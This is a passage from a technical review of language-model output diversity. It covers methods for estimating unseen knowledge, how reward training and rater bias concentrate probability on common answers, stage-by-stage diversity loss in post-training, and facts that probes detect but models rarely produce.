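| GPT-3.5 | 868 | 1,064 | 82% | 523 | 706 | 74% |
| Llama 3, 70B | 1,432 | 1,706 | 84% | 1,777 | 7,564 | 23% |
| Llama 3, 3B | 1,035 | 1,331 | 78% | 1,374 | 3,002 | 46% |
| Mistral 7B | 753 | 1,194 | 63% | 859 | 1,276 | 67% |
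| Qwen 2.5 7B | 444 | 1,162 | 38% | 763 | 763 | 100% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 120 | 201 | 60% | 213 | 686 | 31% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 148 | 241 | 61% | 193 | 752 | 26% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 100 | 515 | 19% | 298 | 306 | 97% |

Li and colleagues conclude that models typically express only 20–50% of their estimated knowledge. But the shares in the table run from 19% to 100%, and only five of the 18 fall between 20% and 50%. Their other two tasks, a biomedical search test and open-ended prompts, mostly gave lower shares, between 10% and 31%.

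They checked the method by hiding part of the data and predicting how many new theorems the hidden part contained. The predictions were close when the hidden part was one, two or three times as large as the visible part. This is good evidence for short extrapolations, but the totals in the table use t = 100, which is far larger than the logarithm of n, about 13 even with 600,000 theorem names requested.

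They chose t = 100 partly because the estimates stopped growing at around 80. But the smoothed formula levels off on any data, so the plateau isn't evidence that the models were running out of theorems.

Some of the estimated totals contradict each other. For Mistral, the researchers estimated a total of 1,723 anatomical diseases, which are one category in the Disease Ontology, but only 1,276 diseases overall. For DeepSeek-V3, they estimated 241 theorems but only 203 mathematical concepts, including theorems. The errors at t = 100 must therefore run to hundreds of items in some cases.

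### Does a small Llama know more theorems than Claude?

Taken literally, the table's estimates mean that Claude 3.7 Sonnet's knowledge covers about 200 theorems, while that of a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, small enough to run on a laptop, covers about 1,300. Li and colleagues note that GPT-4o has a higher estimate than GPT-3.5 despite a lower observed count, and that this fits expectations because GPT-4o was trained on more text. By the same standard, Claude's ranking far below a small Llama model is evidence against the method as a measure of knowledge.

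More likely, Claude's lists were nearly all the same. Fermat's last theorem, the Pythagorean theorem and Gödel's incompleteness theorems each appeared exactly 4,994 times in its replies. These counts also suggest that the tally included only about 5,000 of its replies, not 30,000. But a shortage of replies can't be the main reason for the low total, because DeepSeek-V3 gave the Pythagorean theorem 29,999 times in 30,000 replies and its total is nearly as low.

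The small Llama varied its lists much more. Some of its valid names may be lucky guesses, since a model that put mathematicians' surnames before the word "theorem" would sometimes produce a real name in 600,000 attempts. Li and colleagues point out that knowing a theorem's name is different from understanding it.

The estimates therefore reflect how varied each model's lists are more than how much mathematics it has learned. Gemini 3 Flash similarly gave the fewest names in fresh sampling but the most under exclusion prompting. Exclusion prompting on theorems would show whether Claude can name more of them, but Li and colleagues leave the extraction of rarely produced knowledge to later work.

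### An estimate holds for one prompt

Llama 4's 100 articles about a physicist were all about Stephen Hawking. No answer appeared exactly once, so the Good-Turing estimate of the missing mass is zero. The smoothed formula with k = 8 also predicts no new answers for any t, and the KnowSum estimate would be that the articles cover 100% of the physicists the model can name. However, *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models* reports 58 valid names from the same model under exclusion prompting.

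A million draws would make the estimate more precise, but they would still measure only how often this request produces an article about each physicist. A name with a probability of one in a billion here might be the most likely answer to a question about who discovered radium.

In KnowSum's own checks, the estimate also depended on the prompt, as well as on the sampling settings. Clearer instructions, longer lists, a higher temperature and turning truncation off raised both the number of theorems seen and the estimated total. None of these changes adds to the model's knowledge, so an estimate of that knowledge should have stayed the same.

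Spangher and colleagues used three sources, including a language model's suggestions, to collect short instructions that improve a prompt. They then estimated how many such instructions they had not yet found. They note that this estimate covers instructions their sampling process has not yet drawn, but excludes any that no sampling process could find.

Without truncation, every string has some probability, so with unlimited sampling any model would eventually name all 2,558 theorems in the reference sources, even if it had learned nothing about mathematics. The total from unlimited sampling would therefore not measure knowledge. An estimated total is meaningful only for a specific prompt, sampling settings and number of draws.

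### What counts as a draw

The Good-Turing argument treats every draw as equally likely to be the one set aside, and it fails if later answers depend on earlier ones. With exclusion prompting, a model that follows the instruction not to repeat earlier answers gives each answer exactly once, so n₁/n is 100% no matter how few answers remain. Follow-up requests have the same problem.

List requests are easier to handle. The 20 theorems in one reply depend on each other, but separate replies to the same prompt are independent, like the packs of trading cards to which Eriksson compares such data. The solution is to treat each reply as one draw and count how many replies contain each item. If 60 theorems appear in exactly one of 1,000 replies, the next reply should contain about 0.06 new theorems on average. Eriksson shows that the original formula remains accurate for such data when t is at most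 1, provided the lists have a maximum length.

Repeats within a reply should then count only once. If a disease appears in only one reply, but that reply gives its name and two synonyms, KnowSum counts it three times. Such repeats were probably common, since GPT-4o's 3,000 replies contain 3,794 mentions of Alzheimer's disease.

### What counts as the same answer

Grouping errors have a large effect on these estimates because they change the number of answers seen once. Suppose 20 of the 60 such answers in the example are just unusual wordings of common ones. Merging them with the common answers lowers the estimated missing mass from 6% to 4%. Long extrapolations change more, since at t = 100 with k = 8, each answer seen once adds nearly eight to the predicted number of new answers. Grouping too broadly can hide new answers and make the estimates too low.

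Some errors remain even after checking against reference works. Mistral's most frequent "theorems" include "List of Theorems" (574 appearances) and "Theorem" (279). Li and colleagues treat two names as the same theorem if they lead to the same web page. For MathSciNet, however, they use the search term as the identifier, so a theorem found there under two names could count twice.

Stories and essays have no reference list, and their estimates depend entirely on the rule for grouping replies. If every reply counts as different, the estimated missing mass is 100%, and McCabe and colleagues' starting formula for the total divides by zero. In such cases they instead use an estimate based on how strongly the replies imply one another.

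Their work also shows that a small sample can miss possible answers. Research on detecting false answers often uses ten samples per question. Under a simple model in which the second most common answer is half as likely as the first, the third is one-third as likely as the first, and so on, ten samples will on average miss at least one answer whenever there are more than four possible answers.

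## How training makes some answers rare

An assistant's replies are usually less varied than the text its model learned from. In *Generative Monoculture in Large Language Models*, Wu, Black and Chandrasekaran (2025) compared human reviews of 742 books on Goodreads with language models' reviews of the same books. The human reviews were probably in the training data. On a scale from 0 (negative) to 1 (positive), the human averages for each book covered the whole range, while Llama-2-chat's were mostly above 0.85.

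Wu and colleagues suspected that post-training was the cause. Some of its stages reward replies that score well, and a short calculation shows how a reward changes the probability of every answer.

### The optimum of reward training

In preference tuning and reinforcement learning, each reply y has a reward r(y), and training raises the average reward. To keep the model close to its original behaviour, developers often subtract a penalty for moving away from it. The penalty is a number β times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the measure that Zhang and colleagues used to compare stated probabilities of US states with web counts. Training then tries to maximise

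J = Σ P_new(y) r(y) − β KL(P_new, P_old).

The distribution that does this best is

P*(y) = P_old(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z,

where Z is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To check this, solve the equation for the reward, which gives r(y) = β ln [P*(y) / P_old(y)] + β ln Z, and substitute the result into J. Most of the terms cancel, leaving

J = β ln Z − β KL(P_new, P*).

Z does not depend on the new distribution, so J is highest when the divergence is zero, which happens when P_new equals P*.

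The new probability of a reply is proportional to its old probability times exp(r/β). The exponential is always above zero, so every reply that was possible before stays possible, as *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proves. But a reply can become extremely rare. Suppose two replies start out equally likely and one has a reward 0.1 higher. The higher-reward reply ends up 2.7 times as likely as the other if β is 0.1, and about 22,000 times as likely if β is 0.01.

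### Raters who prefer familiar text

Zhang and colleagues, the team that proposed verbalized sampling, argue that human raters add to the narrowing because they prefer familiar text. Psychologists have found that people tend to like things more when they have met them often or can take them in easily. Zhang and colleagues call the resulting preference typicality bias, and they write the reward as

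r(y) = u(y) + α ln P_old(y).

Here u(y) is the real quality of the reply and α is the strength of the bias. The base model's probability stands in for familiarity, because the model learned from an enormous amount of ordinary text. Substituting this reward into the optimum turns the bias into a power of the old probability:

P_new(y) is proportional to P_old(y)^γ × exp(u(y)/β), with γ = 1 + α/β.

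If α is twice β, the power γ is 3. The table applies it to four answers of equal quality.

| Answer | Old probability | Cubed | New probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.4 | 0.064 | 0.64 |
| B | 0.3 | 0.027 | 0.27 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.008 | 0.08 |
| D | 0.1 | 0.001 | 0.01 |

The cubes add up to 0.1, and dividing each by that total gives the new probabilities. A was four times as likely as D and is now 64 times as likely. A user who wants a 95% chance of seeing D now needs 299 samples instead of 29. Rarer answers lose much more. One that was 400 times less likely than the most likely answer becomes 64 million times less likely.

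Raising probabilities to the power 3 is the same as lowering the temperature to one third, except that it applies to whole replies rather than single tokens. It therefore also reduces the probability of answers that can be worded in many ways. Suppose two equally good answers each have a total probability of 0.2, but one has a single wording and the other has ten wordings at 0.02 each. After cubing, the answer with ten wordings is 100 times less likely than the other.

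To measure the bias, Zhang and colleagues took 6,874 pairs of replies from HelpSteer, a dataset of human ratings. Both replies in a pair answered the same prompt and had the same rating for correctness. The reply that a base model assigned a higher probability tended to be rated more helpful. With two different base models, the estimates of α were 0.57 and 0.65, and an advantage of one standard deviation in probability raised a reply's odds of being rated more helpful by 42% to 47%.

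Across four preference datasets and five base models, the preferred reply was the more probable one in 52% to 62% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. These pairs were not matched for correctness, so some of the excess may come from replies that were both more probable and better. One dataset used ratings from GPT-4 instead of people and showed the same bias, so using models as raters is unlikely to remove it.

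Even the matched pairs allow another explanation, since two equally correct replies can differ in clarity, and clear writing may be both more probable and more helpful. The measurement also doesn't establish the size of γ, because Zhang and colleagues estimated α from the average log-probability per token, while the formula uses the log-probability of the whole reply. For a reply of 100 tokens, a weight of 0.57 on the average is a weight of 0.0057 on the total. The power γ would then be about 1.06 if β is 0.1 and 1.57 if β is 0.01. The bias probably exists, but the power of 3 is only an illustration.

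### An objective that favours one answer

Training can narrow a model's outputs even when the ratings are unbiased. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025) argue in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse* that the optimum of the training objective often puts nearly all the probability on one kind of answer. The ratio between two answers' probabilities grows exponentially with their difference in reward, and developers sometimes set β, the weight on the KL penalty, as low as 0.001. At that value, a reward advantage of 0.01 makes one answer 22,000 times as likely as another that started out equally likely.

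They also consider answers with equal rewards, which are common when a program marks each answer right or wrong. The exponential factor is the same for all correct answers, so their relative proportions do not change. If one correct method was four times as likely as another in the starting model, it is still four times as likely at the optimum, however small β is. Typicality bias that raises probabilities to the power of 3 would make that ratio 64 to 1.

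The two accounts are compatible. Rewards from a learned judge of quality can reflect the raters' preference for familiar text, while rewards from a unit test do not. With either kind of reward, the answers that were most likely under the starting model keep their advantage unless something in the reward offsets it.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and attributes the collapse to the goal of maximising average reward, with the penalty only limiting it. For example, if two correct answers have probabilities of 40% and 10%, the model produces the likelier one four times as often, so training reinforces it four times as often, and its lead can grow even though the rewards are equal. With a penalty, training to the optimum would restore the original ratio, but real training may have no penalty or may stop long before that point.

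Supervised fine-tuning has no reward, so none of this applies to it, but training on a narrow set of example replies can also narrow a model's output.

### Which stage narrows the answers

Some developers publish a copy of the model, called a checkpoint, after each stage of training. The stages are usually supervised fine-tuning, then direct preference optimization (DPO), then reinforcement learning. DPO is a form of preference tuning that trains the model on pairs of better and worse replies without a separate reward model.

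Parikh gave several series of checkpoints the prompts from the one-word census, 20 times each, and counted how often their answers matched the most common answer among the 105 models. Zhang and colleagues had the checkpoints of Tülu 3 70B continue poems and scored how different the continuations were.

Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, followed the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 model along separate training routes. The Think version writes out its reasoning before answering, and the Instruct version answers directly. On 15 tasks, they sampled 16 outputs per prompt and used embeddings to measure how much the final answers differed in meaning.

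In *The Alignment Tax*, Liu (2026) drew ten answers to each question in TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, and counted the questions for which all ten answers fell into a single group. The answers came from checkpoints of Zephyr, an assistant built on the base model Mistral 7B.

| Model and measure | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After DPO | After reinforcement learning |
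|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3.1 32B, answers matching the common one | 23% | 54% | 58% | 57% |
| OLMo 3 7B, answers matching the common one | 25% | 37% | 43% | 42% |
| Tülu 3 8B, answers matching the common one | 5% | 22% | 19% | 18% |
| Tülu 3 70B, diversity score for poems | 45.4 | 20.8 | 10.8 | not stated |
| Olmo 3 7B Think, share of the base model's diversity | 100% | 38% | 34% | 38% |
| Olmo 3 7B Instruct, share of the base model's diversity | 100% | 62% | 39% | 34% |
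| Zephyr, questions with a single group of answers | 0% | 1.5% | 4.0% | no such stage |

Supervised fine-tuning brings the largest change in every row except Zephyr's. Preference tuning also reduces variety. It roughly halved the remaining variety in Tülu's poems, and *Narrative Flattening* (2026) cites earlier work in which models trained on human feedback gave less varied output than the fine-tuned models they started from.

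Liu concludes that DPO causes the collapse and that supervised fine-tuning largely preserves diversity, but the evidence for attributing the collapse to DPO is thin. The measure counts only questions whose answers all fall into one group, so it would miss a drop from eight kinds of answer to two. The figures for Zephyr are also small compared with the effect of the grouping method. In Liu's main experiment, grouping answers by shared word pairs left 40% of questions with a single group, while grouping them by embeddings left 79%. Tülu 3 8B reached only 0.5% after all its training, so the severity of the collapse depends on how developers train a model.

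Karouzos and colleagues attribute the difference between Think and Instruct to the models' training data. Think was trained on about 2.3 million examples of reasoning by two other models, whereas Instruct's examples came from a wider mix of sources. But Instruct's developers started from Think after its supervised fine-tuning, not from the base model, and a second round of supervised fine-tuning raised diversity from 38% of the base model's level to 62%. Because the two versions also differ in starting point and format, the comparison supports their explanation but can't separate the effect of data from the effects of those differences.

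When Karouzos and colleagues made Think skip its reasoning, its answers became less accurate but hardly more varied, apart from a small gain in stories. Format alone therefore does not explain Think's narrow range of answers. However, most models in the census gave less conventional words with reasoning turned off, so the effect may depend on the model or the task.

### Comparing raw text with a reply

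The step from base model to supervised fine-tuning is the hardest to measure. A base model that receives "Name a tree" may continue with "Name a flower" and other instructions, because lists of instructions occur in its training text. Its output then looks varied even if it would nearly always name the same tree when it did answer. Parikh warns that this inflates the base models' scores, and the 5% match for Tülu's base model probably reflects it.

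Zhang and colleagues' comparison with a base model is fairer than most because continuing a poem suits a base model well, though a rambling continuation can still count as diverse. Karouzos and colleagues sampled every model at a temperature of 0.6, although the base model's developers recommend 1. This probably understates the base model's diversity, and therefore how much diversity is lost in training.

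Whether post-training appears to increase or reduce diversity also depends on the measure. Word sequences were more varied in Think's stories than in the base model's (0.80 versus 0.23), but meaning was less varied (0.20 versus 0.54).

Parikh avoids the problem of non-answers by reading probabilities directly. For each category, he took about six of the panel's most common answers and compared the probabilities that each checkpoint assigned to them. The base models already ranked the panel's favourite first in 56% to 68% of categories, against 17% by chance. For OLMo 3.1 32B, this figure was 68% both before and after supervised fine-tuning, but the favourite's average share of the total probability assigned to these answers rose from 44% to 58%.

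So fine-tuning mostly kept the order of these answers and widened the gaps between them, much as raising their probabilities to a power above one would, even though this stage has no raters. The test covers only the panel's top answers, so the base model may have given some other tree an even higher probability.

### Whether the base model already had the favourite

Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, argue that models learn their favourite answers in pre-training and that fine-tuning only reveals and strengthens them. They first measured the similarity between replies to each of the 100 requests from the Hivemind study. After supervised fine-tuning, the average was above 0.7 for most requests, and later stages raised it only a little. This is weak evidence by itself, since Schaeffer and colleagues found a similarity of about 0.7 between replies with different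 main ideas. The comparison also included no base model, because it is difficult to get usable replies from one.

The experiments with metaphors are more informative. Fine-tuning the base model Llama 3.1 8B on about 950 general examples and 30 metaphors about subjects outside the test taught it the format without suggesting what to compare time or doubt to. Clear favourites appeared among its metaphors for four of the five subjects tested.

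The researchers then added one metaphor per subject to the training data and tested the model with the same wording as the training example. When the added metaphor used the comparison the model already made most often, that comparison made up 48% to 92% of the replies. When it used the sixth most common comparison, the share was only 1% to 12%. After they added "Time is a sandwich", the model did not start comparing time to a sandwich, and 48% of its replies still compared time to a river.

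Fortier and colleagues found that five to seven copies of an implausible metaphor were enough to teach it to a model. Their conclusion that fine-tuning can amplify a favourite but not introduce one is therefore too strong. Developers' datasets can be thousands of times larger and repeat an idea far more often. *Character-Name Concentration in LLM Fiction* (2026) reports that Hamilton and Mimno traced one open model's habit of writing about Elias and a lighthouse to 3,053 stories in its post-training data.

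"Serendipity" may be another word that models come to favour only after pretraining. OLMo 3.1 32B's base model never gave it in 199 answers to "Pick a word", so its probability there was probably below 1.5%. After supervised fine-tuning, it made up 14% of answers. Preference tuning then reduced its share to 7%, and reinforcement learning reduced it to 2%. Parikh found the word in only 395 of 2.15 million fine-tuning examples, but some of those examples show a tool that returns random words, and "serendipity" is the word it returns most often. The tool examples are a plausible source of the preference, but nobody has tested this by retraining the model without them.

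Base models can also become repetitive without any extra training when the text they continue begins like an assistant's reply. Fortier and colleagues had three base models complete the sentence "Time is ...". With a plain introduction, Llama's comparisons ranged from a rubber band to a worm. When the text began with "Sure! Happy to help.", 87% of Llama's comparisons were to a river, while 85% of OLMo's and 76% of Qwen's were to a thief.

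In *Towards Physical Intuitions for Alignment Dynamics*, Samanta, Holtzman and West (2026) studied this dependence on the prompt with 15 random choices, such as picking a digit or rolling a die. They used 100 openings for the reply, from "According to my calculations, the number is" to a drum roll, and collected 2,000 valid answers for each. The number a base model gave most often varied greatly with the opening. After supervised fine-tuning, nearly every opening gave the same distribution, which closely matched one of the base model's 100 original distributions. Later training stages mostly shifted more probability to the numbers already common.

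A base model may be quite predictable after any single opening and still give many different answers when the opening changes. Fine-tuning removes much of that sensitivity, so rewording a request adds less variety than it did before. Repeated sampling from one prompt would not reveal this kind of narrowing.

Samanta and colleagues chose the matching distribution from 100 candidates after seeing the fine-tuned model's answers, and the best match among that many will look fairly close even by luck. However, a distribution from one model family also matched the fine-tuned answers of the other. The researchers could not find a match for open-ended requests such as naming a colour.

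*3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026), another study of number choices, compared 15 base models with their fine-tuned versions and found that a base model's choices did not predict which numbers the tuned version would favour. The models avoided round numbers only after tuning, but they already avoided the lowest and highest numbers before tuning and did so more strongly afterwards.

A base model's most common answers often survive fine-tuning, which strengthens them more easily than it replaces them. But post-training can make new answers common if the data repeats them enough, or make one of several already common answers dominant. In Fortier and colleagues' comparison of Llama checkpoints, the dominant metaphor sometimes changed between the base model and the finished assistant.

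### How much of the loss is the loss of errors

A model's outputs become less diverse when it stops making mistakes, since there are usually many more wrong answers than right ones. Karouzos and colleagues separated this effect from other causes of narrowing on six tasks with checkable answers by measuring diversity again among only the correct outputs. If training narrowed the outputs only by removing errors, the correct ones would be as varied as before.

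The result depended on the task. Among correct outputs alone, 83% of the lost diversity was still missing on a test of formatting instructions, and 57% to 64% was still missing in mathematics. On two programming tests the figures were 38% and less than 10%, so most of the apparent narrowing there came from the removal of faulty programs.

Stories have no such check, but a language model compared them. Think and Instruct lost 63% of the base model's variety in creative writing, yet the judge preferred their work to the base model's in more than 97% of comparisons. The judge may favour familiar text. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) finds that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing as a judge. Any such preference would then come mostly from earlier training, so using a judge with less post-training would not remove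 it.

### Training that keeps more answers

The formula for the optimum also suggests a remedy. Two answers a and b end up equally likely when

r(a) − r(b) = β ln [P_old(b) / P_old(a)].

In the example with four equally good answers, D starts at 0.1 and A at 0.4, so D needs an extra reward of β ln 4, or about 1.4β, to match A. Giving B and C suitable bonuses too brings all four to 25%. GX-Chen and colleagues base a training method on this. From the good answers in a sample, the method picks an anchor that had a high probability under the starting model, then raises the rewards of the less likely ones to bring their probabilities up to the anchor's. They report more diversity with no loss of quality in language models and in a model that designs molecules.

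The method needs to judge reliably which answers are good. If a reward model scored Tibetan sky burial 2 out of 10 as a topic for a history book, that answer would get no bonus. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes dividing each reward by the answer's current probability. This also cancels the advantage of common answers, and it depends on the reward in the same way.

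Other methods change what the model learns from. *Direct Diversity Optimization for Diverse Successful Trajectories in Preference Post-Training* (2026) describes diverse preference optimization (DivPO), which trains on pairs whose preferred reply is both good and rare, and some variants of DPO that allow ties between equally good replies. In *Pairwise Preference Reward and Group-Based Diversity Enhancement for Superior Open-Ended Generation* (2026), the reward depends partly on how much the replies in a group differ in meaning. *Improving Diversity in LLM Short Story Generation* (2026) uses extra pre-training on varied fiction, followed by reinforcement learning that rewards variety.

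Ordinary supervised fine-tuning can help too. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* (2026) finds that some models start out more varied than the target text and others less, and that fine-tuning can move either kind towards the target. This fits the results for Olmo 3 Instruct, which regained diversity during a second round of fine-tuning that drew on more sources. Later stages then reduced Instruct to 34% of the base model's diversity, slightly below Think's 38%. Karouzos and colleagues infer that broader data delays the loss of diversity but does not change the final level, though two related versions of one model are limited evidence for this.

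Further training does not always make a model's answers less varied. DeepSeek's commercial models V3-0324 and V3.2 come from the same base model, but V3.2 went through more training. In the census, V3-0324 gave the same word all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories, while V3.2 did so in only 7.

Skipping supervised fine-tuning and DPO preserves the most variety. The Olmo 3 developers also trained versions directly from the base model using only reinforcement learning, with no penalty for diverging from the base model. These versions kept 93% of the base model's diversity on average, which shows that reinforcement learning does not always cause diversity to collapse. Versions rewarded for following instructions kept 99%, while those rewarded for working code kept 88%.

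They were also much weaker assistants. On school-level mathematics problems, they answered 50% to 61% correctly on a single attempt, compared with 93% for Think. Their stories were as varied as the base model's, but the judge preferred them to the base model's only half the time.

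## Facts and training text that the model holds but seldom produces

Training can make an answer extremely rare without removing it from the model. For most requests, nobody can tell whether a rare answer reflects something the model learned, because there is nothing to check it against. Facts and passages of training text are easier to study because they have a correct answer or exact wording that researchers can specify in advance.

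### Ranking the right answer without producing it

Gekhman and colleagues compared internal and external scores for facts in three open models: Llama 3 8B, Mistral 7B and Gemma 2 9B. They gave each model about 1,700 questions on someone's spouse, the author of a work, a musician's record label or the manufacturer of a product. These questions have a single clear answer that is hard to guess.

For each question, the researchers collected the model's greedy answer and 1,000 samples at a temperature of 1. Another language model marked the answers right or wrong. The reference answer did not come up for 64% of questions, and in those cases the researchers added it to the candidates.

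Their measure of knowledge pairs every correct candidate with every incorrect one:

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs).

K depends on the scoring method. The researchers tried three external scores: the probability of the answer's tokens, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model labels the answer correct when a prompt proposes it. A linear classifier produces the internal score from the model's hidden state, the numbers the model computes while processing the question and a candidate answer.

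One question was which company produces the Volvo B58. This is a bus, but BMW makes an engine called the B58. The table shows some of Gemma's scores.

| Candidate | Token probability | Probability of calling it correct | Classifier's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses (correct) | about 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo (correct) | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | about 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
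| BMW | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | about 0 | about 0 | 0.002 |
| K | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

Gemma never produced "Volvo Buses" in 1,000 samples, but the classifier ranked it first. The classifier gave it a score of only 0.465, so it found the best candidate without rating it more likely right than wrong.

The internal score gave a higher K than the best external score for all three models and all four kinds of question. The relative gap averaged 40%. It was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama, which implies roughly 49% for Mistral. Llama's gap was small because asking it whether a proposed answer was correct worked nearly as well as the classifier.

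For 56% of the questions, all 1,000 samples were wrong. For 9% of all questions, the classifier ranked the reference answer above every wrong candidate even though the model had never produced it. For 7.2% of all questions, or about one in eight of those where every sample was wrong, it was also true that no other correct wording appeared and that the reference answer had a token probability below 1%.

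These missing answers limit what repeated sampling can achieve. The greedy answer was right for 21.2% of questions, and choosing the sample that the classifier ranked highest raised this to 23.7%. Accuracy rose to 32.0% when the researchers added the reference answers to the samples, but users can't get this improvement because it requires someone to supply the answer.

### Whether the classifier reads knowledge or adds its own

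The classifier cannot have learned the tested facts in training, because Gekhman and colleagues trained it on 2,000 other questions and removed those that overlapped with the test. It is also far too simple to store thousands of facts about marriages and record deals. The information it uses to rank the candidates must come from the model's computations, but that information could be something other than the fact in question.

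For example, the classifier might detect whether a name belongs to a real person or company. The reference answer always does, while some of the model's wrong answers may be invented. The training examples could encourage this, since each right answer was the model's greedy answer and each wrong one was sampled at a temperature of 2, which tends to produce odder text. Pure luck is a less likely explanation, because the spouse questions averaged more than 200 candidates each.

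A good control compares the right answer with real answers to other questions of the same kind, such as the names of other books' authors. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (Ruscio and Thompson, 2026) made this comparison for the first token of the answer in 13 models with up to 14 billion parameters. The paper used three methods to look for the token in the models' intermediate computations, and checked one method against a version of it trained on random labels. In a substantial fraction of the failures, the right token still stood out from the alternatives. This makes it less likely that a preference for real names explains the whole effect.

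Hidden states may instead show how strongly two things are associated, whatever the relation between them. *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?* (Cheang, Chan and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a model that wrongly names Chicago as Barack Obama's birthplace because Obama and Chicago often appear together. About 16% of Llama 3's wrong answers relied on such associations.

Existing detectors were poor at distinguishing these errors from correct answers, scoring 0.48 to 0.69 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They scored 0.86 to 0.93 for other errors. A classifier that detects only strong associations could still do well on Gekhman and colleagues' questions, since the person most closely associated with a book is often its author.

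In *Masked by Consensus*, Ashuach, Gretz and colleagues (2026) tested whether the information is specific to the model. They used classifiers on hidden states to predict whether a model would answer a question correctly. For factual questions, another model's hidden states often worked about as well as the model's own, which suggests that the classifiers partly detect how hard a question is.

However, two models were both right or both wrong on about 80% of the factual questions, so whether one is right is a good predictor of whether the other is. On the questions where only one was right, a model's own hidden states predicted its correctness better than the other model's did in all nine factual comparisons, by about 5%, but not in mathematics. Models therefore seem to hold some information about their own recall of facts, though the effect is modest.

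The strongest objection is that output probabilities may already contain most of the knowledge that seems hidden. In *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025), classifiers picked the right option more often than the models did, but a model can choose the wrong option simply because it is biased towards one reply.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) reports an extreme case in which a model with 0.6 billion parameters judged whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. The model said yes every time, although half did not follow. A classifier that used its hidden states ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time. Ranking them by the difference between the model's own output scores for "yes" and "no" was right 89% of the time. The score for "yes" was too high throughout,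 and subtracting a constant from it raised accuracy from 50% to 81%.

This bias cannot explain the gap Gekhman and colleagues found, because K depends only on the order of a question's candidates, and adding the same amount to every candidate's score leaves that order unchanged. A more relevant result from Villuri and colleagues is that, with 8 billion parameters, the classifier's advantage over the output scores fell to less than one percentage point. Their tasks were artificial logic problems and mazes, so the gap for facts may not shrink in the same way, but Gekhman and colleagues tested no model above 9 billion parameters.

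### Recognising an answer is not the same as knowing it

In *The Future of Facts*, Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026) compared recognition with recall by teaching eight open models 150 invented facts, such as the cure for a made-up disease. The models learned to judge whether a proposed answer was correct before they could produce the correct answer themselves. When training moved on to unrelated facts, they also kept the ability to judge answers longer than the ability to produce them.

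Davidson and colleagues then replaced the answers in the training text with new ones. The models switched to producing the new answers but accepted both old and new as correct. Accepting an answer therefore doesn't show that a model favours it over others. K is a stricter test than acceptance because the correct answer must score higher than the alternatives. But a model might rank a bus maker first because it can rule out the other companies, and the result depends on which alternatives are listed.

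Ruscio and Thompson show that a model can recognize an answer and still fail to give it in full. They raised the score of the correct first token to a level typical of the model's successful answers. In most models, this made the token the top choice in a majority of failures, but most of the full answers were still wrong. The first token may be just a common first name, so the model can start correctly and still name the wrong person.

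### Facts that return with more context

A fact that seems to exist only in a model's hidden states may come out under a different prompt. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if a model could supply it after reading the Wikipedia text that precedes it, such as the text leading up to the name of the club where Oasis played its first gig.

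A fact counted as known only if the model also answered four questions about it without that text. The answer was the club for two of these questions and the band for the other two. The model had to answer each question correctly in more than half of its eight attempts.

GPT-5 and the Gemini 3 models had stored 95% to 98% of the facts by this definition, but they could not directly recall 26% to 34%. Rare facts were much harder to recall than to store. Gemini 3 Pro had stored 94.5% of facts from the least visited pages and could recall 63.3% of those it had stored. For the most visited pages, it had stored 99.5% and could recall 84.6% of those.

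The definitions create part of the gap. A fact counts as stored if the model passes at least one of two tests, but as known only if the model passes all four. If the model had an independent 90% chance of passing each test, 99% of facts would count as stored and only 66% as known. Real results are not independent, and some of the gap remains under a fairer comparison that counts only questions in the original direction. GPT-5 still missed about 17% of its stored facts on those questions.

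Calderon and colleagues suggest that what others call hidden knowledge may be recall that depends on context. If they are right, a better prompt would produce some answers that never appear in 1,000 samples. The supporting text could also help a model guess, but the researchers tried to exclude facts that could be guessed from it.

Reasoning before answering can also bring out these facts. In *Thinking to Recall* (Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues, 2026), three models made up to 100 attempts at each question. With reasoning turned on, they answered more questions correctly at least once, in some cases nearly twice as many. Most of the questions asked for a single fact and so needed no reasoning in the ordinary sense.

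Part of the gain came from extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think." repeated many times, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. Recalling related facts gave a further gain, but invented facts in the reasoning made a wrong final answer more likely.

More varied guessing could produce a similar improvement over 100 attempts. But Calderon and colleagues found that models designed to reason were more consistently correct when they reasoned, which is a sign of better recall. Reasoning also recovered 40% to 65% of the stored facts that these models could not recall directly, and far fewer of the facts they had not stored. The two studies used different models from the earlier work on hidden states, so it is unclear whether reasoning would bring out the answers that never appeared in that work.

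### The probability of a memorised passage

*LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of what models know rarely check what the models saw in training. Research on memorised text usually starts with a passage from the training data. Researchers give the model the opening and check whether it continues the passage word for word. The usual test looks at one greedy continuation and gives a yes-or-no result.

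*Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction* (Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues, 2024) replaced that result with the probability that the model reproduces the rest of the passage, typically the next 50 tokens, exactly. This probability is the product of the tokens' probabilities, as it is for any response.

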